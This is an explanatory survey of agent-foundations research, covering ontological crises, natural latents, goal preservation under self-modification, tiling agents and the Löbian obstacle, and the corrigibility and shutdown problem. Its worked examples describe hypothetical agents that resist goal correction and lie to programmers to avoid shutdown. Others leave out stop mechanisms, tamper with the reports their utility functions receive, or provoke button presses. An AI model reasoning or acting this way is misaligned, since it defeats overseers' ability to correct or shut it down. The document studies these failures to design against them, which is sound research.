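An ontological crisis can occur only if an agent's goal is expressed in its own concepts and those concepts change. The agent doesn't have to be maximizing anything. Suppose a wildlife agency has a duty to protect a species of frog, and biologists discover that the frogs belong to two species, one common and one rare. The agency has to decide what its duty now covers, even if it has never ranked all possible outcomes. AIXI, by contrast, maximizes expected utility perfectly and never faces the crisis.

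De Blanc's formalism adds a complete utility function to these two conditions. The function assigns a number to every old state, so the agent can compare any two of them, and φ can average the numbers. The middle square's 0.496 depends on this, because an agent that only ranked the old squares would have no numbers to average. De Blanc also wanted completeness across models. Programmers would assign utilities in one model they understood, and the method would extend them to every other model before anyone switched the agent on.

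Without the completeness assumption, the last step of the procedure changes but the problem remains. Preferences that leave some pairs of states unranked can often be represented by a set of utility functions, with one state preferred to another when every function agrees. The agent could carry each function over to its new model with the same φ. The hard part is finding φ, which depends only on how states change and what the sensors show, not on utilities. Wentworth likewise locates the conceptual difficulty in what values point to, not in the values themselves.

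### Natural abstraction and its theorems

Much of the translation would be unnecessary if different learners tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth's natural-abstraction programme starts from the hope that they do. He argues that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents the programme's main theorems using two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value, and redundant if either part alone determines it. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately one. Alice can work it out from any sizeable chunk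 of the gas, and once she knows it, the details of one chunk tell her almost nothing about a distant one.

The first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Anything that can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone, can be worked out from any variable that explains the connection between them.

The second theorem concerns translation. Suppose Alice's and Bob's variables are both mediators. Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well. Her variable therefore satisfies the definition of redundancy.

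The theorems also hold approximately, which *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier forum post, describes as a major piece missing from previous work. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records which side came up more often in the first. The second batch almost always has the same majority, so someone who saw only that batch would have an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair flip. The first theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

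An exact natural latent exists only when X₁ and X₂ each determine the value of some shared quantity and are independent given that value. Two sisters' heights, for example, don't meet this condition, because you can't work out the shared genes and upbringing that explain their correlation from either height alone.

In an ontological crisis, Alice's model is the agent's old model and Bob's is its new one. De Blanc's temperature goal would still apply after the move to quantum physics if both theories made the same predictions about the chunks of gas, because any new variable that explained the connection between the chunks would determine the temperature. Neither theorem involves a utility function, but both assume that agents have exact probabilities.

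The assumption of identical predictions is demanding, since an agent usually replaces a model because the model predicted badly. For instance, de Blanc's four-square model predicts that an agent will see the right end after moving three steps right from the left end, and his five-square model doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require identical predictions only about two parts of the world, so they could still apply to areas where the old model worked. The agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into those parts.

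*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) indicates that near-agreement may not be enough. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits each. Alice is almost sure that they are copies of each other but leaves a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰ that they are unrelated. Bob is almost sure that they are unrelated but leaves the same small chance that they are copies. About 50 bits of evidence would cancel either agent's initial confidence, which is few compared with the million bits in each string. Yet Alice's approximate natural latent contains the whole string, while Bob's contains nothing.

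### Evidence and open problems in 2025

The evidence that real learners converge on the same concepts is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concepts. They also cite the discovery of human-interpretable concepts in neural networks, successful mergers of separate networks, and a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues of similarities between networks' internal representations. None of this shows that the shared concepts are natural latents. Shared training data could also explain much of the similarity between networks, because they learn from photographs and text that people made.

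The mathematics is still changing. In October 2025, Lorell (2025) reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found a mistake in a result that he and Wentworth had published about two months earlier. They had claimed that redundancy approximately survives when one resamples a latent variable. Lorell gave a new proof, for both redundancy and mediation, that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

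In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) calls natural latents a major foothold but writes that he now focuses mainly on finding the next one and doesn't yet know what it will look like. The existing theorems help identify which information a high-level description should contain. They help him much less with how to represent that information or which laws connect the variables. He understands even less about how neural networks come to represent the structure of their environment.

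His alignment plan is to look through an AI's concepts for a good target and direct the AI's search towards it, which requires the AI to have a suitable concept. One commenter on the update doubted that an AI would have one, arguing that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work and so could be natural for people but not for an AI.

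## Goals that survive self-modification, from 2013

An agent that can rewrite its own program may replace its goal, even if it knows exactly what the goal refers to. Omohundro argued in 2008 that it usually won't, because it will judge the rewrite by its current goal. His argument leaves open how the agent values its future and how it can know what its rewritten self will do. Later researchers turned both questions into mathematical problems.

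Suppose an agent tends a greenhouse. Its utility each day is the share of its plants that are healthy, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, so all the later days together count nine times as much as today. If the agent keeps its present goal, 80% of the plants stay healthy each day, for a total of 0.8 + 9 × 0.8 = 8. It could instead replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. From tomorrow it would have no reason to water anything, and only 10% of the plants would stay healthy. By its present function, that future is worth 0.8 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.7, which is less than 8, so the agent keeps its goal.

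The agent would still give up its goal for a good enough offer. The owner might promise to install sprinklers in return, which would keep 95% of the plants healthy from tomorrow on. Changing its goal would then be worth 0.8 + 9 × 0.95 = 9.35, so the agent would accept.

### Three ways to value the future

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved an early version of the argument. He showed that his agent, which modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected value, never changes its utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped the requirement of a strict increase and found that the conclusion depends on how the agent calculates value.

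Their agent acts in cycles, as AIXI does, but each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the utility function, or the whole policy, that the agent will use in the next cycle. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent can make any modification at any time. Real machines would have less freedom to modify themselves, so a proof that this agent won't misuse its freedom also applies to them.

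The value of an action *a* in cycle *t* is an expected sum of discounted utilities:

Q(*a*) = E[*u*(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*(*h*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*u*(*h*ₜ₊₂) + …]

Here *h*ₜ is the history up to and including cycle *t*, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the greenhouse. The formula doesn't specify which utility function *u* to use after a modification, or which policy the agent should expect its later actions to follow. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these points. The last two columns apply their definitions to the greenhouse, without the sprinklers.

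| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | 8 | 1.7 |

For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal whatever else it does, because no other future can score higher. This is true even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that enters its moves as text and discovers that it can instead enter a command that resets its utility function. After resetting it, the program only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. They leave open whether it would then care only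 about its own survival or not care whether anyone shuts it down.

An ignorant agent expects to go on acting as it does now even after wrecking its own circuits. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may wreck them by accident. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they treat it as separate from its environment, as AIXI is.

Only the realistic agent preserves its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by that function in every situation the agent reaches. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and could switch to a policy that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so switching has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy,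 and an optimal agent won't do it. The agent may still rewrite itself into a faster program that behaves the same way, or adopt a policy that would act badly only in situations that can't arise.

### What the theorem needs and what it leaves out

This result assumes exact probabilities, a complete utility function and a first policy that maximizes perfectly, which is most of the expected-utility model. But the utility function can score whole histories of actions and observations, not only final outcomes, so goal preservation holds for a wider range of agents than Omohundro's argument about the chess robot and its off switch covers.

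Everitt and colleagues exclude utility functions that score the modifications themselves, so the theorem doesn't cover a function that gives the agent credit for adopting a corrected goal. They also assume that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself, which rules out the sprinkler offer. The theorem makes it unnecessary to use a utility function that penalizes every modification, and such a function would also discourage harmless improvements.

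Preserving the original goal is desirable only if the goal is right. If the designers specified it wrongly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. It will also undo some designs meant to prevent such mistakes. Suppose the greenhouse agent's program replaces its utility function as it learns which plants the owner wants. Those replacements are harmful by the standard of its initial function, so the agent will rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a built-in habit of trying new things if experiments reduce its expected utility.

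The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the information that its utility function receives. The realistic chess program might alter the program that runs the chessboard to make it report wins, even though the chess program won't redefine winning.

### Agents that act only on proof

Everitt and colleagues' agent knows exactly what each modification will do. A machine that designs a more capable successor can't work through everything the successor will do, but it may be able to prove something general about the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this approach in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent tiles if it approves of successors that share its goals and way of deciding, and those successors approve of others like themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

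Proof is required because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goal, a billion rewrites would produce a thousand corruptions on average.

In the simplest case, a parent agent has a goal and a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes arithmetic. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe, meaning that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. The parent is deciding whether to build a child that follows the same rule with the same theory. By inspecting the child's program, the parent can prove that the child will act only when T proves the action safe. Before it can approve the child, it must also prove that the child's actions will actually be safe. LessWrong's page *tiling agents* describes trust in this setting as the ability to prove that whatever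 later agents conclude will be true.

Let □φ mean "T proves φ". The parent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every claim φ that the child might act on. Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible for a consistent theory:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about theories like T. (A) If T proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it. (B) T knows that it can combine proofs: from □(φ → ψ) and □φ, it can derive □ψ. (C) T knows that (A) holds, so it proves □φ → □□φ. Arithmetic is also rich enough for a sentence to refer to its own provability. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. T can then prove each of the following:

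1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from step 1 by (A).
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from step 2 by (B).
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from step 3 by (B).
5. □L → □□L, by (C).
6. □L → □φ, from steps 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from step 6 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
8. L, because step 7 is what L is equivalent to.
9. □L, from step 8 by (A).
10. φ, from steps 7 and 9.

Suppose φ is "opening the valve is safe". If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves that opening the valve is safe, even if it is not. A theory that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The case where φ is 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

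The parent can still approve any particular action by proving for itself that the action is safe. But if it had to do this for every action, it would be doing all the child's thinking in advance.

This difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, doesn't involve utilities or probabilities. An action either meets the safety condition or doesn't, and the agent never has to compare two actions that do. The obstacle would therefore affect a program that has a single safety rule and maximizes nothing, provided it accepts a successor only on the basis of a proof in their shared theory.

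### Partial escapes and their costs

One workaround is for the parent to build a child that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T with the added principle that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same principle about T+1, and so on. A parent that uses T+10 can approve a child that uses T+9, but the tenth descendant uses T itself and can't approve another agent like it. Starting from an infinite index doesn't solve this, because any descending sequence of such indices ends after finitely many steps. Later generations can also prove less. For some general laws, they can prove every individual case but not the law itself.

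Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which trust never falls below a fixed level. The first is an infinite series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which trusts the next. The plain version fails because T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every index by one, so trusting T₁ amounts to trusting itself. To block this, they let Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. T₀ can check this for any given number but can't prove it for all numbers, so it can't convert its proofs in general. The drawback is that T₀ proves that some number does encode such a proof, so an agent using T₀ would believe that set theory is inconsistent.

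The second construction, parametric polymorphism, adds an unspecified whole number *k* to the theory. If *k* is greater than zero, the agent can infer from "the theory proves φ" that φ holds with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. So when the child proves an action safe for *k* steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for *k* − 1 steps. The theory has a model for every value of *k*, so someone reasoning about the agent from outside can see that its trust extends to any finite number of steps. But it isn't clear what *k* would mean to the agent, or what believing such a theory would involve.

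Both constructions show that Löb's theorem doesn't make tiling impossible. But neither gives an agent beliefs that anyone would want it to have.

### Trusting a successor too capable to predict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted the parent to approve the child without knowing what the child would do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves, and a player who could predict them all would be just as strong. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a more capable successor.

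In the logical models, the principle lets the parent prove facts about all the child's actions at once, such as that the child's motors run only after the child has found a valid proof. The parent can't simulate the child and check each action. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent doesn't follow the principle, because it knows the policy it is handing control to.

Probabilistic agents had a further problem because probability theory lacked the tools for self-reference that logicians had developed. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein supplied some of these tools in research for MIRI. Their reflective oracles let an agent hold probabilistic beliefs about itself and agents like it. But these oracles assume a form of computation that can predict the output of any program, including its own, so the agent trusts its successor because it can foresee what the successor will do.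 Vingean reflection is meant to work without that ability.

### Whether to leave the problem to capable AI

Christiano doubted that people needed to solve stable self-improvement in advance. He thought an AI capable of designing powerful successors could probably also tell whether they would do what it wanted, since they would resemble it and rely on the same insights. The problem would be serious only if the AI understood why it was so capable but not why it had good motives, even though it wanted to find out and people were available to explain. He considered this unlikely, especially if people had already built one AI that did what they wanted.

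Yudkowsky replied that everything depends on what Bostrom had called a competence gap. An AI that specialized in mathematics and programming might be able to improve itself before it could judge which improvements were safe. He conceded that early work would have no advantage if the AI matched all the mathematicians who might otherwise work on the problem, had reached that level without improving itself, and already had well-chosen preferences. He expected the actual gap to be much larger than in that case.

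Another defender of the research gave the example of a person whose mind runs as software that they can edit. Someone who made a billion edits by ordinary judgement would probably end up with very different values or stop functioning. A more careful person would stop long before the billionth edit, because ordinary judgement couldn't give them enough confidence in each one.

On either argument, a tiling theorem doesn't help if the AI's goals are wrong from the start, because it would only help the AI preserve them. Early work is useful if the first capable AI has acceptable goals but poor judgement about its successors, and can't or won't wait until its judgement improves. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how likely that combination is.

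### Tiling theorems for expected-utility maximizers

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give some basic results of this kind, which they call mathematical sketches. They define one agent as trusting another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance.

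Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, since paying would only lose it $10. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would make itself pay, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

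The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy in one calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's utility depends on its outward behaviour, not on how it produces that behaviour. A world that penalized agents for being written in C++ instead of Python would be unfair. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. In a fair world the two policies have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because an unfair world could penalize agents for tiling. But this agent never has to trust its later self, because it makes all its decisions at once.

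A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press either a green or a red button on two occasions, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is 0.8 × $5 = $4 for red and only 0.2 × $10 = $2 for green. It therefore presses red, although it would do better by rewriting itself to press green both times.

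Demski and colleagues' main theorem assumes that such traps don't occur. It says that an updateless agent choosing one action at a time never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- *Fine-grained fairness:* modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and later choosing the same action anyway.
- *Limited self-modification:* each modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation, and can't force it to modify itself again.
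- *Knowledge of decision procedure:* the agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it needn't know which action the rule will select.
- *Action coordination:* the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination of present and later actions.
- *Faith in joint argmax:* if the agent leaves the later action to the rule that selects the best combination, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew that action.

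Suppose the greenhouse agent could rewire itself today so that it is sure to open the vents on the next hot day. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then opening the vents anyway, which can't be better than the best combination of an action today and an action on the hot day. Rewiring gains the agent nothing, because the last three assumptions imply that it can expect that combination's full value if it takes the best ordinary action today and waits until the hot day to decide what to do then.

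The theorem uses expected utility throughout. The agent needs a prior, a utility function and the ability to maximize exactly, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent needed only a safety condition and a proof system. These stronger assumptions let the agent trust its later choices without knowing what they will be, and without the odd beliefs that the logical workarounds require.

Its weakest point is faith in joint argmax. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also admit that the limits on self-modification are severe. They hope to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. But the early beliefs of a reasoner that uses this method can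 be almost arbitrary, which is a serious problem for an agent that bases its decisions on its earliest beliefs.

The follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, replaces faith in joint argmax with an assumption that allows some error, but it still assumes that parent and child share a single set of estimates. If the child formed its own estimates, the proof would need an account of how one agent values a future that another will control. The follow-up suggests looking for that account in Demski's September 2025 manuscript, *Communication & Trust*.

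Demski and colleagues would eventually like to apply such theorems to trust between people and machines. If people had good reason to trust an AI's decisions, they wouldn't want to change them. If the AI trusted people in the same sense, it wouldn't interfere when they modified it or shut it down. The 2025 theorems don't extend to that case. They apply to an agent and a later self that have the same utility function, while developers correcting an AI are usually trying to give it a different one.

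## Corrigibility as the design of a utility function, 2010–2019

A maximizer that preserves its goal will also preserve a mistaken goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether developers could write a utility function that gives an agent no reason to resist correction. By their definition, a corrigible agent must accept correction, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and ensure that any agents it builds are also corrigible.

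Soares and colleagues rejected two simple answers. The first was to add penalties for deception and for blocking the off switch. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers would then search for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers didn't want to build a system that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail.

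The other answer is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it learns from people's reactions. This doesn't help when the mistake is in the rule that tells the agent what to learn, because the agent isn't uncertain about that rule. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

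### Three steps and a button

Soares and colleagues studied shutdown as a small, precise case of correction. In their model, the agent first takes an action *a*₁. The programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent observes *o*, which includes whether they pressed the button, and takes a second action *a*₂. Its utility function *U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) scores the whole sequence, and the agent chooses both actions to maximize expected utility.

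The programmers start with two utility functions. *U*ₙ is their first attempt at describing normal work, which may be flawed. *U*ₛ rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a function *U* that meets five conditions:

1. *U* gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. *U* gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
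4. *U* gives it a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes *U*ₙ.

The third condition guards against an agent that wants to shut down but can't reach the button. Such an agent might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this condition, on the grounds that it might be good for an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

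### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The simplest combination uses *U*ₙ if no one presses the button and *U*ₛ if someone does. Let *c* be the utility of shutting down after a press. If the agent had only *U*ₛ, any *c* higher than the utility of carrying on would make it shut down. In the combined function, the size of *c* also determines whether the agent wants the button pressed.

Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, which has a probability of 0.5. It could instead tell its programmers a reassuring lie. This takes some effort, so the action is worth only 9, but it raises the probability that the button stays unpressed to 0.9. The expected utilities are

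EU(default) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*

EU(lie) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

The agent lies whenever *c* is below 7.75. The paper's Theorem 1 says that such a threshold exists for any action that lowers the chance of a press at some cost in *U*ₙ. The proof gives the threshold as

*v* − *p*χ/δ

Here *v* is what the manipulative action is worth if the button stays unpressed, and χ is how much more the default action is worth in that case. *p* is the chance that the button stays unpressed after the default action, and δ is how much manipulation raises that chance. In the example, 9 − 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 7.75.

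Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the agent can provoke a press. If the action that does this is worth 9 and lowers the chance of an unpressed button to 0.1, the agent will take it whenever *c* is above 10.25. Any value between 7.75 and 10.25 avoids both problems, and Soares and colleagues suggest the maximum value of *U*ₙ, which is 10 here. But this range narrows when the agent gives up less utility by lying or provoking a press. If it gives up 0.1 instead of 1, *c* has to be between 9.775 and 10.025. The right value also changes as the agent's prospects change. An agent that has just won the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it did when its programmers chose *c*.

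These theorems depend on the agent scoring futures with and without a button press on a single scale, so that it will accept a small loss in one kind of future to make the other more likely. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved more general results from conditions on an agent's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, extends the 2015 results to agents that maximize a single stream of rewards. Theorems 1 and 2 concern only one way of combining *U*ₙ and *U*ₛ. They don't rule out a utility function over whole histories that gives manipulation itself a low score, though its programmers would have to define manipulation without leaving loopholes.

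### Utility indifference

Instead of fixing *c* in advance, programmers can have the agent calculate it. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in a 2010 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes as the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. In the 2015 version, the agent's utility is

*U* = *U*ₙ if the button stays unpressed

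*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*₁) if someone presses it

The correction term *f* makes the two cases equally good in expectation:

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | unpressed; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*₁]

The first part of *f* makes up for the normal utility the agent loses through a press. The second part cancels whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down. Adding *f* to the expected value of *U*ₛ leaves E[*U*ₙ | unpressed; *a*₁], so each first action has this expected utility whether or not a press follows. In the example, the default action is now worth 10 in both cases and the lie 9. The agent gains nothing by changing the odds of a press, so it doesn't lie. It also shuts down after a press, because *f* depends only on the first action and so adds the same amount to every second action.

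This utility function meets the first condition, and the fifth on a suitable reading, but it fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Adding a mechanism that stops the machinery on command would lower *U*ₙ by 0.01. If the machinery can't stop, pressing the shutdown button leads to an accident with a *U*ₛ of −1,000, whereas a safe shutdown has a *U*ₛ of 0. Without the stop mechanism, the agent expects a utility of 10 if the button stays unpressed. If someone presses it, the correction is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which raises −1,000 to 10. With the stop mechanism, the agent expects 9.99 in both cases. It therefore leaves the mechanism out, however bad the accident and however small the reduction in *U*ₙ from including it.

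The second failure occurs because the agent evaluates each action on the condition that the button stays unpressed. Suppose *U*ₙ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected value of *U*ₙ given an unpressed button is then 10, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in criticizing evidential decision theory. The agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as if it prevented the bad luck. An agent that can't reach the button might commit to doing damage after bad luck, so that someone else will press it. The agent also has a reason to interfere with programmers who would shut it down after what it considers good news.

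Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the second failure. Jessica Taylor developed such an approach, known as causal indifference, in 2016. Her agent asks what would happen if something from outside set the button's state, without treating that state as evidence about the coin. In that calculation, the coin is equally likely to land heads with or without the arm, so the arm has no benefit. According to Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, this agent also prepares for shutdown and avoids building helpers that can't shut down, but has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. According to Arbital, such an agent might also misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world.

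The first failure looked harder to fix in 2015, because indifference works by compensating the agent for a bad shutdown. The fourth and fifth conditions also conflict. An agent that works exactly like a *U*ₙ-maximizer before the shutdown button is pressed won't give up any *U*ₙ to remain easy to shut down. An agent that puts preserving its shutdown behaviour above all else might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building, where stopping every machine at once could injure people nearby.

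Soares and colleagues concluded that a solution might require "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely", but they didn't know what could replace it. Their expectation that agents would resist shutdown had also come from this framework.

### Holtman's repair

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in Eindhoven, kept the framework but changed the correction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020), a revision of a 2019 paper, tests his agents in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button after step 6.

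Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the press never happens. Raising the value that electric cars have after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent lobbies for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one, as expected from Theorems 1 and 2.

Holtman's agent receives a single correction at the moment of the press:

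*f* = *V*(normal goal) − *V*(stop goal)

Each *V* is the total future reward that an agent with the goal in parentheses could expect from the current state, measured by that goal. After the press, the agent can expect *V*(stop goal) from its work, and the correction brings its total to *V*(normal goal). It would have had the same total without the press, so it stops lobbying.

The timing of the correction removes the benefit of managing the news. By the time the arm presses the button, the coin has already landed tails and no more utility is available under *U*ₙ, so the compensation is 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. In Holtman's simulation, an agent with the 2015 correction takes a gamble that comes with such an arm even when its chance of winning is only 30%. Holtman's own agent takes the gamble only at even odds or better. But because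 it is indifferent to the button, it gives no weight to the possibility that the gamble will cause a press, and Holtman acknowledges that it falls short of full corrigibility in this respect.

He attributes part of the 2015 paper's first failure to its model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. His agent stores its goals inside the world and judges changes to them by its present goals, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. For example, the agent could get 50 after a press if its stop goal is intact, but only 20 if it has tampered with that goal. The correction subtracts 50 in both cases, so tampering leaves the agent 30 worse off. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its stop goal as long as there is some chance of a press.

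But this reason doesn't apply to the equipment the agent will need after the stop button is pressed. In one simulation, a process will disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent won't give up a single car to prevent this. Holtman therefore adds a sixth condition, that the agent must maintain whatever it needs to shut down successfully. He enforces it with a penalty of 10,000 if the reward available under the stop goal falls below a set level. With the penalty, the agent protects electric car production. It also chooses a stoppable controller for a second petrol line, whereas before it was indifferent to whether the controller could be stopped.

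The penalty doesn't cover every helper. The stop goal counts only finished cars, so it gives the agent no reason to make a helper stoppable if that helper builds only petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can stop, since the agents may want to give those helpers new tasks later. His claim to satisfy the fourth condition relies partly on this expectation, which he argues for but doesn't prove.

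Small disturbances can also end the agent's indifference. If disabling the button raises production by 1%, the agent disables it, so Holtman relies on engineers to make tampering take a lot of resources. If the correction is only 90% of its proper size, the agent gains a weak incentive to lobby. An outsider can also bribe the agent with six petrol cars to delete the correction, after which it immediately starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its goals raises the bribe needed to just over 5,000 cars, but would also lead the agent to put great effort into protecting itself from unlikely dangers such as meteorites.

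Holtman found another failure when he tried to remove an assumption from his proof. The correction subtracts the utility that an agent with only the stop goal would get. His agent could therefore build a device that slows electric car production only when it detects such an agent. The device would never operate in reality, but it would lower the subtracted amount and so increase the agent's compensation. The agent would then lobby for an early press of the stop button to collect the compensation sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. He prevents it with a more complicated correction, in which the imagined agents carry the same stored goals as the real one, so the device cannot tell them apart.

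Holtman proves that his agent follows the stop goal after a press and its normal goal otherwise, even with the sixth condition's penalty included. The proof assumes that the agent can always prevent changes to its goals, and it uses exact maximization and exact values for two hypothetical futures. This is evidence that utility maximization is compatible with a good deal of corrigibility, but only when certain quantities cancel exactly. Holtman reports that an agent can satisfy all six conditions and still lobby for other reasons.

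### Learners that don't notice interruptions

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a narrower problem, in which people occasionally interrupt an agent that learns from rewards, for instance by making a robot stand still for three rounds. An agent is safely interruptible if these interruptions don't teach it to avoid being interrupted.

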